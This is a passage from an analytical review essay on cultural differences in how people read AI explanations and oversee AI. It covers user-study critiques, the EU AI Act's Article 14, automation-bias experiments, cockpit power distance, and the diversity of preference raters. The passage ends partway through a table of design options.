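Peters and Carman list several other cultural differences that might matter for AI explanations, including how much detail people prefer. They cite a study by Klein and colleagues (2014), *Influencing Preferences for Different Types of Causal Explanation of Complex Events*, in which college students judged explanations of the American economic collapse of 2007–08 and the sudden success of the US military in Iraq in 2007. Some explanations named a single cause, while others listed several causes or described how they were connected. Malaysian students of Chinese ethnicity preferred complex explanations more than American students did.

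However, the difference between the two nationalities disappeared when students could not compare simple and complex explanations. Peters and Carman don't mention this. The condition without a comparison is closer to real use of AI, because someone whose loan application fails normally gets only one explanation. Both events were also American, so the American students may have felt they already knew the details.

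People who like detailed explanations may still find them hard to use. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a survey of the field, describes an experiment with 100 people in which longer explanations slowed participants down and left them less satisfied.

### Explaining a person and explaining a machine

People in two countries who explain a nurse's behaviour differently may still explain a machine's behaviour in the same way. Morris and Peng also asked American and Chinese students about the causes of physical events and found no such difference in their answers. In *Making sense of (exceptional) causal relations* (2015), participants from four very different cultural backgrounds judged causes in much the same way, by whether an action had led to the outcome. If a loan applicant sees a credit-scoring program as a thing rather than a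 person, cultural differences in how people explain each other's behaviour may not affect how she judges the program's explanations.

The argument is stronger if she sees the AI as something like a person, but it is unclear which populations see AI that way. Peters and Carman cite a study in which non-WEIRD participants emphasised how artificial a virtual agent was, while WEIRD participants emphasised how human it was. But in the ten-country chatbot experiment, people in Indonesia, India and Nigeria found GPT-4o more humanlike than people in the United States and Germany did. The argument seems more convincing for a chatbot that talks in the first person than for a coloured map over an X-ray.

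The argument also uses "internal" in two senses. In psychology, an internal explanation of behaviour refers to someone's character, beliefs or desires. Peters and Carman call an AI explanation internalist if it is meant to describe the factors that determined the model's output, such as which details of a loan application counted most. But "we declined your loan because your debts are high" doesn't refer to beliefs or desires. If a human loan officer had made the decision, a psychologist would probably count the applicant's debts as part of the officer's situation. Many of the explanations that Peters and Carman call internalist may therefore already suit people who look for external causes.

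Some of the rewordings have the same weakness. In the original version of another pair, an AI called ShapeBot "knows" what it is looking at because it "realizes" certain facts. In the externalist version, it classifies the object because that is its task when it receives those facts, which tells the user almost nothing new. A classifier's rules are also part of the classifier, so it is debatable whether citing them makes an explanation externalist.

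The two Wiski versions differ more. The new one tells a learner how the exercise suited other people at her level, which could help her judge the recommendation. But if Indian learners preferred it, we couldn't tell whether they liked the externalist style or the extra information, which American learners might like just as much.

Changing only the verb in an explanation can still affect how people judge an AI system. Hindennach, Shi and colleagues (2023) found in *Mindful Explanations* that when explanations used mental verbs such as "think", people rated the system as more aware and, as a result, held it responsible. Peters and Carman note that some cultures have no close equivalent of Western concepts such as "think" or "belief", so a translator may have to change the meaning. Both are good reasons to avoid "thinks", but the first applies in every country where people respond to such verbs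 in the same way.

A more thoroughly externalist explanation would cite something outside the system, such as "We declined your loan because the central bank doesn't allow loans to people whose debts exceed 40% of their income". This gives the applicant a rule she can look up, but it is a good explanation only if the system actually applies that rule. If the model learned from past decisions and rejected her application because of her postcode, the explanation would mislead her, however natural it sounded.

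Many everyday explanations of machines don't fit well into either the internalist or the externalist category. In a study of self-driving cars, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024) distinguish explanations that cite a mechanism, a purpose or what would have happened otherwise. "The car slowed down to let a cyclist cross" gives a purpose. A passenger could take that purpose as a goal inside the car or as a rule of the road, so there may be no clear answer to whether she prefers internalist or externalist explanations.

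### Liking an explanation and using it well

The argument ends with a prediction about satisfaction and trust, but people can like an explanation, and trust an AI more because of it, without getting better at spotting its mistakes. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* describes an experiment with over 1,500 people in which explanations made participants more likely to accept an AI's decisions, even when the decisions were wrong.

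Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. With one style of explanation, users follow 90% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones, so they make 82 correct decisions. With a style they like better, they follow 95% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones, and make 78 correct decisions. Users would rate the second style higher in a satisfaction survey, but with it they make fewer correct decisions than the 80 they would have made by accepting every answer without reading the explanations.

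A culturally unfamiliar explanation might even help people if it makes them stop and think, but it might also make them ignore good advice. To find out, researchers would have to record how people respond to both right and wrong advice, as *Fool Me Once?* (2024) does with 85 clinical participants. The participants see an AI's suggestion about a medical image with no explanation, a written explanation, a coloured map of the image, or both the text and the map. The researchers judge each kind of explanation by whether it helps people tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones. The same design would work in several countries.

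Nationality may also be the wrong focus. Ahn and colleagues (2025) cite research suggesting that people's judgments of an explanation depend on individual traits, such as how they make decisions. Peters and Carman themselves warn that sorting users into individualist and collectivist can become stereotyping, and suggest that preferences may depend on the application. For example, a woman in Seoul might want to know the rules behind a rejected visa application, but the inner workings of the AI that made her medical diagnosis.

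### What 206 user studies tested

To see whether researchers had considered cultural differences, Peters and Carman reviewed studies that asked people about AI explanations. They searched three databases for work published between January 2012 and July 2022 and found 206 studies, nearly all from 2019 or later.

| | Number of studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tested internalist explanations | 183 of 206 | 88.8% |
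| Considered explanations that cite social rules, contexts or functions | 7 of 206 | 3.4% |
| Showed no awareness that culture might limit their results | 193 of 206 | 93.7% |
| Did not report participants' country or region | 99 of 206 | 48.1% |
| Had only WEIRD participants | 87 of the other 107 | 81.3% |
| Generalised beyond the population they had studied | 75 of those 107 | 70.1% |

None of the studies compared how people respond to internalist and externalist explanations, so we can't tell from them whether Peters and Carman's prediction is right, even for Americans.

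The 81.3% figure excludes almost half of the studies, which didn't report where their participants came from. The true share could be anywhere from 42%, if none of those studies had only WEIRD participants, to 90%, if all of them did. It is probably nearer 90%, because the most common recruitment website in these studies was Amazon Mechanical Turk, and about 80% of its workers are in the United States, according to research cited by Peters and Carman. Among studies that did report a location, 53 included the United States, five China and four India, while only one mentioned Africa.

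The 70.1% figure probably overstates how many researchers meant to make claims about all of humanity. Peters and Carman counted a study as generalising if it contained even one sentence such as "users prefer X" instead of "our participants preferred X". Researchers often write like this without thinking about other countries, but that oversight is part of the problem. Studies with broad conclusions didn't have more diverse samples than the rest. Of the 87 studies with only WEIRD participants, 72% generalised, compared with 60% of the other 20, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

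Peters and Carman also examined 34 reviews of such studies, published up to September 2022. Of these, 28 (82.4%) did not mention that cultural differences might affect how people respond to explanations, and 32 (94.1%) did not comment on WEIRD samples. Only one warned against overgeneralising from experiments, and it then made broad claims itself. In total, 28 of the reviews drew conclusions that were not limited to a particular population.

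Peters and Carman searched only for publications in English, so they may have missed a good deal of Chinese research. But Wardatzky, Inel and colleagues (2024) found a similar problem in *Whom do Explanations Serve?*, a review of 124 papers on explanations for recommendations, such as which film to watch or what to buy. The participants in those studies mostly came from specific groups that don't necessarily represent the people who use recommender systems.

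Studies of AI explanations can leave out many cultures for practical reasons. For example, *Do Expressions Change Decisions?* (2025) tested the tone of AI explanations on 845 people. Because the materials were in English, the researchers accepted only participants living in six English-speaking countries. This was a reasonable way to make sure participants understood the text, but the results may not apply to people who read explanations in another language.

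All this shows that researchers have rarely looked for cultural differences in how people use AI explanations. It doesn't show that the differences exist.

### Health workers and a yellow doll

Okolo, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *If it is easy to understand, then it will have value*, studied people whom most of this research leaves out. They interviewed 35 community health workers in rural Uttar Pradesh, one of India's poorest states. The workers provide basic care in families' homes, including for newborns. All were women, with an average of 14 years' experience, and 28 had no more than a high school education. Most had never heard of AI.

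The interviews went as follows:

1. The researchers gave each worker a life-size baby doll, which they had coloured yellow to imitate jaundice, and an iPad with an app for diagnosing the disease.
2. She photographed the doll. The app contained no real AI and displayed a diagnosis that the researchers had chosen in advance, such as moderate or severe jaundice.
3. The app then displayed two explanations in Hindi, based on LIME and SHAP. These are popular methods for showing which parts of an image pushed a model towards or away from its answer.
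4. She described her thoughts aloud as she looked at each explanation, and said which she preferred and whether she would find such explanations useful.

The LIME version shaded the influential parts of the baby's body yellow and the rest grey. The SHAP version showed the photo three times, once for each level of severity, with yellow boxes on the parts that counted most towards that diagnosis and green boxes on the parts that counted least. Jaundice reaches the hands and feet only when it is severe, so a model might classify a case as moderate partly because the feet are not yellow.

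All the workers struggled with these explanations. Their mistakes were often reasonable:

| On the screen | What it meant | What some workers took it to mean |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow areas on the body | These parts influenced the diagnosis | These parts have jaundice |
| Photos labelled mild, moderate and severe | The evidence for each possible diagnosis | One baby's illness changing over time, or several different babies |
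| One photo larger than the others | The diagnosis the model was most confident in | An older child |
| "95% confidence" | How sure the model was | A body temperature of 95°F |

Only one of the 35 workers could make good use of the bar that explained the colours. The researchers had already replaced the red in the original designs because staff at a local health organisation warned that health campaigns use it to mean danger. But the workers also associated green with safety and yellow with a warning. When the researchers replaced the colours with outlines and written labels, a few workers began to understand the explanation, but most still thought the outlines marked symptoms.

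Translation also caused some confusion. The closest Hindi word to "predicted" can also mean "prophecy". One worker took it to mean that the app's diagnosis was uncertain and that a doctor would give the real one. Her misreading of the word led her to a sensible view of the app.

Okolo and colleagues report that most workers trusted the app's diagnosis before seeing the explanations, which then reinforced that trust. Many compared the app to a thermometer or a blood pressure monitor, and one said that "a machine can never be wrong". When an explanation didn't fit what they knew about jaundice, they tended to doubt themselves instead of the app. This resembles the "AI authority" that Kapania and colleagues described in India. Okolo, Kamath and colleagues had found something similar in 2021, when they interviewed 21 health workers in rural India. *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026) summarises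 that study as finding that the workers knew little about AI, were fairly open to it, and often assumed that it couldn't be wrong.

We don't know how much the explanations increased trust, because everyone saw them and the study didn't measure trust before and after. The study also can't show over-reliance, because it didn't test whether the workers would accept an obviously wrong diagnosis, such as severe jaundice in a healthy-looking baby. Still, an explanation that people misunderstand can't help them catch many errors, and if it also makes them more confident in the AI, it could do harm.

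The health workers wanted explanations anyway. Many hoped to learn from them, since they had received only a few weeks of medical training. They also expected explanations to help them convince families that the diagnosis was not arbitrary and that the baby should see a doctor. One worker wanted to say less, because "explaining too much would cause the villagers to worry or panic". Experiments in which one person reads an explanation alone at a computer would miss that these women wanted explanations partly to show to other people.

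The results might partly support Peters and Carman, since the workers turned an explanation of the model into a story about the baby, which could reflect a habit of looking for causes outside the agent. But they may also have done so because the app had drawn yellow shapes on a picture of a baby, and these women had years of experience with jaundice and almost none with AI. Americans with the same education and job might have made the same mistakes. The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effects of Indian culture from those of schooling, professional habits and unfamiliar technology. Okolo and colleagues mostly blame the methods, which other researchers designed for AI developers.

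The workers liked the idea of having explanations but couldn't understand them, a problem that a satisfaction survey could easily have missed. They didn't reject the explanations as unsatisfying, although Peters and Carman's argument might lead us to expect that they would.

### Testing explanations across cultures

To test Peters and Carman's prediction directly, researchers would give people in at least two countries the same AI advice, some of it right and some wrong. They would randomly assign each participant to see an internalist or an externalist explanation, with the same facts in both versions. They would then check whether the externalist version helped people more in some countries than in others.

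This would take a large sample. Suppose the externalist version raised satisfaction by 0.2 standard deviations more in India than in the United States. To detect that difference reliably, researchers would need about 780 people for each version in each country, or more than 3,100 in total. Most studies in this field are far smaller.

Asking participants how they explain human behaviour would also help. If those who cite roles and circumstances also prefer externalist explanations from an AI, that would support the argument much better than a difference between two national averages. Peters and Carman similarly recommend recording each person's nationality, ethnicity, country of residence, home language and cultural values, then checking which best predicts how they respond.

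Recent international research has come close to testing whether people from different cultures need different explanations. In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025), 634 people in the United States, Germany and Australia and 205 in China made a series of choices between pairs of hypothetical AI systems with different traits, used in medicine, finance or education. This design can show which systems people would pick, but not whether those systems would help them make better decisions.

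A trial planned by the Worldwide Universities Network (WUN) should come closer to real use. *Calibrating Trust Through Explainable AI* (WUN, March 2026) describes an experiment that universities in New Zealand, Canada, Indonesia and the Netherlands will oversee. Half the participants will use a version of ChatGPT that explains how confident it is and why it gave its answer, and the other half will use the standard version. Both groups will ask questions about health, education and mental health, such as what a medical test result means.

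The trial could show whether one set of explanations has similar effects in four regions, but not whether people in different regions need different explanations, because everyone in the first group will get the same kind. The explanations also combine reasons with a statement of confidence, so it will be hard to tell which one had an effect.

Another problem is that WUN wants to know whether explanations lead to "calibrated trust", but the announcement mentions only questionnaires about trust, understanding, confidence and plans to use AI. If Indonesians trust the chatbot more after reading its explanations and the Dutch trust it less, the questionnaires won't show which group is better calibrated. The researchers could find out by including some questions that the chatbot answers wrongly and recording who accepts those answers.

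## What does human oversight assume about the person overseeing?

An explanation helps correct an AI's mistake only if somebody reads it, decides that the AI is wrong and gets the decision changed. Lawmakers and companies often rely on someone to do this without asking much about who that person is.

Suppose an AI system advises a benefits office to refuse a widow's claim because it has confused her with someone of the same name. For a clerk to put this right, five things have to happen:

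1. She notices something odd, such as a date of birth that doesn't match.
2. She judges that the system is wrong, and not that she has misread the file.
3. She is willing to contradict it.
4. She has the standing to do so, meaning that her job allows her to change the decision or hold it up.
5. Her manager, or whoever else has to act, listens to her.

If each of the five steps succeeds 90% of the time when the earlier ones have, the office will correct about 59% of such mistakes (0.9⁵). If clerks are afraid to contradict the system and the third step succeeds only half the time, the figure falls to 33%. Better explanations wouldn't help much then, because even if clerks noticed every problem, the office would correct only 36%.

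Different things could weaken each step. A clerk who reads the screen in her second language may not notice that the date is odd, and one who believes computers are infallible may blame herself for the mismatch, as some of the health workers in Uttar Pradesh did. Respect for authority could affect her willingness to object, while her standing and her chances of being heard depend mostly on her employer. She also has to leave correct decisions alone, because reversing every decision would fix the existing mistakes but introduce many new ones.

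### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's *Article 14* sets out human oversight for "high-risk" systems, such as those that companies use to screen job applicants. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. They must also supply them in a way that enables overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do the following:

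| What overseers must be able to do | Step it mainly supports |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies | Noticing |
| Stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much (automation bias) | Judging |
| Interpret its output correctly | Judging |
| Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Standing |
| Intervene, or halt it with a "stop" button or something similar | Standing |

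Nothing on this list directly addresses whether an overseer is willing to object or whether anyone will listen if she does. An overseer with a stop button can technically halt a system, but she may expect trouble from her boss if she presses it.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. A second person helps most when the two make different mistakes. If each wrongly accepts 20% of false matches, together they will accept 4% if their errors are unrelated, but could accept as many as 20% if both defer to the computer for the same reason.

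The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the same dates for the duties of deployers, the organisations that use the systems.

Article 14 doesn't mention an overseer's language, culture or previous experience of AI. It does require the two people who check a biometric match to have "the necessary competence, training and authority". According to Compliance Kit's business guide, *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*, Article 26(2) requires deployers to choose overseers with these qualities for high-risk systems generally. A broad reading of "competence" would include understanding the language on the screen. Oversight measures must also suit the system's "context of use", which could include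 the workforce. But a company could plausibly comply without considering its overseers' language or its workforce.

The European Commission's guidance has so far addressed which AI systems count as high-risk, but not what makes an overseer competent. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) describes draft guidelines under which human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". A company therefore can't avoid the rules for high-risk systems by having an employee approve each decision.

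*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises the Act for focusing on providers and overlooking much of how design and working conditions cause automation bias. It also questions whether regulators can easily enforce a duty to make people aware of the bias. An inspector can check that the manual contains a warning, but not whether a clerk still has it in mind on her two-hundredth case of the day.

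### Do warnings about AI error work?

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested whether such warnings help. Participants played doctors diagnosing an invented disease from pictures of tissue with dark and light cells. Some learned that mostly dark cells meant the patient was ill, and others learned the reverse. An AI then suggested a diagnosis for 60 samples. It was wrong about ten of them, all with the same mix of colours. Participants then diagnosed 25 more samples alone, which showed whether they kept making the AI's mistake.

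The table gives the share of wrong answers on samples with the mix that the AI got wrong:

| Participants | What they read about the AI | AI on | AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175 Spanish-speaking university students | No reliability information | 29% | 19% |
| | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 198 English speakers recruited online | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| | General warning that AI can be wrong or biased | 17% | 14% |
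| 243 people recruited online | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| | General warning, but never had the AI's help | 4% | 6% |

The general warning clearly helped in the second experiment, but the evidence from the other two is weaker. Vicente and Matute conclude from the first that stressing an AI's errors works better than stressing its accuracy, but the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups didn't differ significantly. In the third experiment, people who had read the warning still got about a third of these samples wrong while the AI was on, while people who worked without the AI got 4% wrong.

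The researchers argue that the warning in the third experiment at least stopped people from copying the mistake later. Once the AI was off, the warned group did not differ significantly from the group that never had its help, while the unwarned group did. However, the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other. The humanlike chatbot results from Brazil and Japan had the same problem, and researchers needed to test the difference directly.

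Most participants didn't need a warning to realise that the AI made mistakes. In the third experiment, over 80% of both the warned and unwarned groups said they had noticed errors, and their average estimates of the error rate were 20% and 19%, close to the true 17%. Yet they still accepted many of the AI's wrong answers. An overseer can therefore "remain aware" of automation bias, as the EU AI Act requires, and still be affected by it.

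None of the experiments compared countries or required participants to have medical training. A doctor might look more closely at a sample, or might trust the AI more after months of good advice. We also don't know whether the same warning would work where people mostly see machines as fairer than officials.

### Whose mistakes do overseers accept?

Overseers can also accept an AI's mistakes about some people more readily than about others. *Human AI interactions in public sector decision making* calls this selective adherence and reports three experiments in the Netherlands on it and on automation bias. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher, and the researchers recorded whether they followed the prediction (described in Alon-Barkat, 2021, an earlier version of the research).

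In the first experiment, 605 people were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than a human expert's, so there was no sign of automation bias. The second experiment, with 904 participants, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human.

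An overall rate of over-reliance would hide differences in how often the overseer corrects mistakes about each group. Suppose a system wrongly predicts poor performance for 100 majority teachers and 100 minority teachers. If the overseer rejects 70 of the predictions about majority teachers and 50 of those about minority teachers, 30 majority teachers and 50 minority teachers suffer from the system's mistakes. The system made the same number of mistakes about each group, so the discriminatory result comes from the overseer's decisions.

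The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. It ran soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority, relying partly on an algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, many of them from ethnic minorities. The researchers suggest that the scandal may explain the result because it may have made officials more cautious. Civil servants may also differ from other people in ways unrelated to the scandal. All three experiments took place in one country, so nationality can't explain why the results changed.

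Nationality could still affect which mistakes people let through, because stereotypes differ from place to place. A test with Dutch ethnic minorities wouldn't show whether an overseer in India accepts wrong predictions about people of a lower caste more readily.

### Contradicting a captain or a computer

Much of the research on national culture and speaking up comes from airline cockpits. In *Culture, Error, and Crew Resource Management*, Helmreich, Wilhelm and colleagues summarise surveys from the 1990s of more than 15,000 pilots in over 20 countries. One measure was power distance, or how far people accept that power is unequal and that juniors shouldn't question their superiors. Across 22 countries, it was highest among pilots from Morocco, the Philippines, Taiwan and Brazil, and lowest among those from Ireland, Denmark and Norway.

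Helmreich and colleagues were surprised by how much pilots' attitudes to automation differed. In data from 18 countries, pilots from places with high power distance liked automation more and were more likely to use it in all circumstances. Across the 17 countries labelled in both of their charts, a country's rank on power distance correlates strongly with its rank on automation, at about 0.76. The researchers suggest that some pilots may treat the computer as a "high status, electronic crewmember not to be questioned".

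If pilots think of the computer as having a rank, a junior pilot who wouldn't correct her captain might not correct the autopilot either. But the surveys didn't measure whether pilots thought of it that way. Countries with high power distance also tended to be poorer, and their pilots may have had different training or aircraft. And pilots who say they like automation may still notice when it goes wrong.

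*Rethinking Pilot Attitudes toward Automation* gives another reason to be careful with such surveys. It reports interviews with American pilots who were about to start flying the highly automated Airbus A320. Those who had flown automated planes before had much the same worries as those who never had, such as losing their flying skills. The researchers concluded that pilots share a set of beliefs about automation, and that surveys pick up these beliefs as well as personal experience.

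They tested this on 562 pilots at another American airline. They used the beliefs from the interviews to predict whether answers to each of ten statements would cluster around one opinion or split into two camps. Nine predictions were right, though some of the splits were slight, which makes the result less impressive. The surveys may therefore partly measure folk theories. If so, a gap between Brazil and Switzerland could reflect what pilots in each country tell each other about automation, and a few well-publicised accidents might change it.

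Others object to the idea that pilots carry a national culture into the cockpit. In *Culture and Flight Deck Operations*, a review of this research for the aircraft manufacturer Boeing, Hutchins, Holder and Pérez (2002) called the usual approach "essentialism". *What Do Cultural Dimensions Reveal about Flight Deck Operations?* explains essentialism as the view that people acquire a culture early in life and show it in whatever they do. Hutchins and colleagues preferred to look at the context in which pilots work.

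Two smaller studies fit this criticism fairly well. *Difference in attitudes toward Crew Resource Management based on nationality* surveyed aircrew from several countries serving together in a NATO unit. Nationalities differed on three of five questions about teamwork, but the differences didn't follow the countries' scores for national culture. The pilots in Kaminska (2021) reported little effect of national culture on safety, perhaps because Western airlines train pilots in similar ways. But they had little or no experience flying with non-Western pilots, so they may not have seen the larger differences.

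### Speaking up and being heard

Accident records reflect behaviour more directly than surveys do. In *Culture and Plane Crashes*, Enomoto and Geisler (2017) compared the number of plane accidents in 68 countries between 1970 and 2012. After adjusting for number of flights, national income and winter weather, they found that a country that scored 20 points higher on power distance had about ten more accidents over the period.

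This doesn't show that deferential co-pilots caused the accidents. Hutchins and colleagues had argued that poorer countries may have more crashes because of worse airports, maintenance and training. Enomoto and Geisler used national income to stand in for all of these, but where they had data, its correlation was only 0.19 with education, 0.14 with investment in airports and 0.05 with spending on airport maintenance. So adjusting for income probably didn't control well for these factors. Power distance also added little to the model, which explained 92.4% of the variation with it and 92.1% when they replaced it with a cultural score that had no significant effect.

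Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021), in *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, analysed what crews said in cockpit recordings from 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018, involving airlines from 42 countries. Assistants marked each turn in which someone raised a safety concern and how the others responded.

Crews spoke up in all but two of the accidents, but junior crew members did so less often where power distance was higher. The odds that a junior's speaking turn contained a warning were about a third lower in a country 50 points higher on the power distance scale, which is half its range. For example, if 14% of co-pilots' turns contained a warning in one country, we'd expect about 10% in a country 50 points higher.

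But power distance did not predict how well captains listened to their juniors, and poor listening was a problem in many places. In 33 of the accidents, crew members repeatedly ignored or dismissed concerns, and the worse they listened, the fewer warnings the recording contained. Before one crash, a flight engineer warned twice that the plane was flying too slowly while the rest of the crew looked for a light near the runway.

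These recordings can't show how often speaking up prevents an accident, because the data exclude flights on which the captain listened and landed safely. Noort and colleagues also had to use the airline's country as a stand-in for each pilot's nationality. They checked only two of the 172 transcripts to see whether two people marked the warnings in the same way.

An employer can make a large difference to whether people expect anyone to listen. Helmreich and colleagues asked pilots at two airlines about safety:

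| Share of pilots who said that | Airline A | Airline B |
|---|---|---|
| they knew where to take a question about safety | 85% | 57% |
| the airline would do something about their safety suggestions | 68% | 19% |

Over half the pilots at Airline B knew where to report a problem, but fewer than a fifth expected reporting one to do any good. AI oversight would have the same weakness in an office that had a well-designed form for reporting the system's mistakes but a manager who never read the reports.

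### How far the cockpit resembles AI oversight

Pilots differ from most people who oversee AI. They train for years, work beside a colleague and find out quickly if something is wrong, and their lives depend on the outcome. A clerk who approves an AI's decisions may work alone and never learn which ones were mistakes. She could therefore defer to the AI more than a pilot would, since she has less reason to look for errors and less confidence in her own judgement.

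It may also be easier to contradict a machine than a captain, because correcting a chatbot doesn't embarrass it. But if the clerk's manager chose the system and has told everyone how well it works, she contradicts him too when she corrects it. Power distance could then matter a great deal, even if she has no particular respect for AI.

The effect of power distance also depends on where people place the AI in the hierarchy. Someone who thinks juniors shouldn't question their seniors might hesitate to overrule an AI she sees as an expert but readily overrule one she sees as an assistant. The experiments that gave AI advice to people from several countries didn't measure this. A researcher could test it by giving people in high and low power distance countries the same wrong advice from an AI, described to half of them as a senior specialist and to the rest as a trainee.

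Aviation has responded by training people to speak up and listen, through crew resource management (CRM). *Cockpit Culture Clash* (Pierobon, 2026) argues that for multinational crews, this training should build a professional culture that takes priority over national norms. That seems a sensible model for AI overseers, and the West Point cadets, who followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the public, give some reason for optimism. But Noort and colleagues found that crews' listening improved over the years mainly at airlines from countries with low power distance, so training that works in Denmark may need changes to work in Morocco, where power distance is higher.

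### The people who rate a model's answers

Some oversight happens before the public ever uses a system. Companies pay people to rate a chatbot's answers, and use the ratings to train it. In the most common version:

1. A rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one.
2. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices by giving each answer a score.
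3. They adjust the chatbot so that its answers earn higher scores.

Raters can notice a bad answer and reject it, but they don't decide what happens next. Their judgement counts only as one of many, and the way developers combine those judgements can remove disagreement between groups. The usual formula for the second step is:

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If raters choose A 70% of the time, the reward model learns to score A about 0.85 points above B. The gap is the same whether every rater picks A 70% of the time or 70% of raters come from a country where everyone prefers A and 30% from a country where everyone prefers B. Either way, the chatbot learns to favour A for everybody.

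Safety ratings have a similar problem when developers keep only the majority's verdict. Suppose 80 raters come from one country, where 20% find an answer offensive, and 20 come from another, where 70% do. Only 30 of the 100 raters object, so the answer counts as safe. Hiring equal numbers from both countries would raise the share who object to 45%, but it would still count as safe, even though most people in the second country find it offensive.

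To avoid losing this information, some researchers publish each person's ratings along with details about the rater. DICES, a dataset from Google researchers (2023), includes safety ratings of 990 chatbot conversations by 173 people in the United States and India, with at least 60 ratings per conversation. With that many ratings, researchers can distinguish a conversation that everyone finds slightly worrying from one that alarms a particular group, which they can't do with the handful of ratings that companies often collect.

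PRISM, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, covers many more countries. Its 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, described what they want from AI, and most also chatted with several language models and rated the replies. Kirk and colleagues conclude that developers need to consider carefully whose feedback they use. However, participants largely chose what to talk about, so a difference between two countries' ratings may reflect the questions people asked as well as how they judged the answers. Most of the countries also have too few participants for a reliable national average.

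Recruiting raters from more countries helps only if the answers they choose between differ in substance. *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 language models did. If two answers about caring for an elderly parent both assume that the parent will move into a care home, a rater in Delhi who finds this unthinkable can only choose the more politely worded one.

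## Does a design tuned to one population fail others, and should AI systems adapt?

A company that tests a warning on people in California and then releases it worldwide assumes that people elsewhere will respond similarly. Differences in attitude between countries are a reason to doubt this assumption, but they don't show that it is wrong. Testing it requires observing how the warning affects people's decisions in those countries.

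### What failure would look like

Researchers could test whether a design calibrates trust worse in one population than in another with the same kind of experiment as for explanations. They would show the design to half the participants from each population and compare how much it changed P(follow | AI right) and P(follow | AI wrong) in each population.

Suppose an AI answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and its developer adds the warning "This AI makes mistakes". People in country A tend to believe machines, so they learn something new from the warning. People in country B are already sceptical, and take it as official advice not to use the AI at all.

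| | Right answers followed (of 80) | Wrong answers followed (of 20) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A, no warning | 95% | 80% | 80 |
| Country A, warning | 90% | 40% | 84 |
| Country B, no warning | 85% | 30% | 82 |
| Country B, warning | 60% | 20% | 64 |

The warning reduces over-reliance in A and causes under-reliance in B. A company that tested it only in A would release it, and users in B would make 18 more mistakes per 100 questions. Measuring only overall reliance wouldn't reveal the problem, because reliance falls in both countries, from 92% to 80% in A and from 74% to 52% in B. The larger drop might even make the warning look more successful in B.

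Real people do seem to differ in how much such warnings influence them. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), participants read AI advice with various disclaimers and rated how much the disclaimers influenced them. The average rating was 3.25, with a standard deviation of 1.26, so some people reported much more influence than others. But people are often poor judges of what influenced them, and the ratings don't measure whether the disclaimers helped anyone catch more mistakes.

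### Drones in three countries

No published experiment seems to have run this test in full. The closest is probably *Influence of Culture, Transparency, Trust, and Degree of Automation on Automation Use* (2020), in which Chien, Lewis and colleagues recruited 120 students in each of the United States, Taiwan and Turkey. The students supervised five simulated drones to keep them from colliding or flying into danger. When a detector predicted trouble, some students got only an offer to reroute the drone, which they could accept with one click. Others also saw the danger marked on the map, so they knew the reason for the offer.

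Without the marking, Taiwanese students accepted about 11 new routes on average, while American and Turkish students accepted about 5. With it, the figures rose to about 15 and 13, and the three countries no longer differed significantly. Acceptance among Turkish students roughly tripled. Showing people the reason for the advice seems to have removed most of the difference between countries, which supports the hope that one good design could work everywhere.

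Chien and colleagues predicted that Taiwanese students would show automation bias, accepting advice from an authoritative source without understanding it, and they consider this confirmed. But the detector was right 90% of the time, and the researchers themselves say that accepting every offer would have prevented all collisions between drones and caused only a few unnecessary detours. The Taiwanese students came closest to doing that, so the clearer problem was that the other groups relied on the detector too little.

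The published rates allow a rough estimate of how often each group accepted justified offers. If 90 of every 100 offers were justified, Turkish students without the marking, who accepted 22 offers, accepted at most 22 of the 90 justified ones, or 24%. Taiwanese students who saw the marking accepted 79 offers, including at least 69 of the justified ones, or 77%. We can't estimate over-reliance from these rates, because either group could have accepted all ten unjustified offers or none of them. Students could also reroute the drone by hand, so rejecting the offered route didn't always mean ignoring the alarm.

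The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. Only 30 students per country used each version, and the analysis treats each student's two sessions as if they came from different people. The researchers also compared the countries separately for each version, and report no direct test of whether the marking changed acceptance more in one country than in another. The marking also didn't improve every outcome, as drones spent more time in hazard areas when students saw the dangers marked than when they got only the offer.

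The same students also searched for targets with an image-recognition aid, and could ask for a sharper picture before deciding. *The Effect of Culture on Trust in Automation* reports that the Turkish students trusted the aid least but also checked it least, for about 42% of targets, compared with 48% for the Americans and 51% for the Taiwanese students. A designer who assumed that sceptical users check more, and so gave them fewer reminders, would have been wrong about the Turkish students.

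### Six ways to design for the world

A developer who worries about such differences has several options, and can combine them.

| Option | Best case | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
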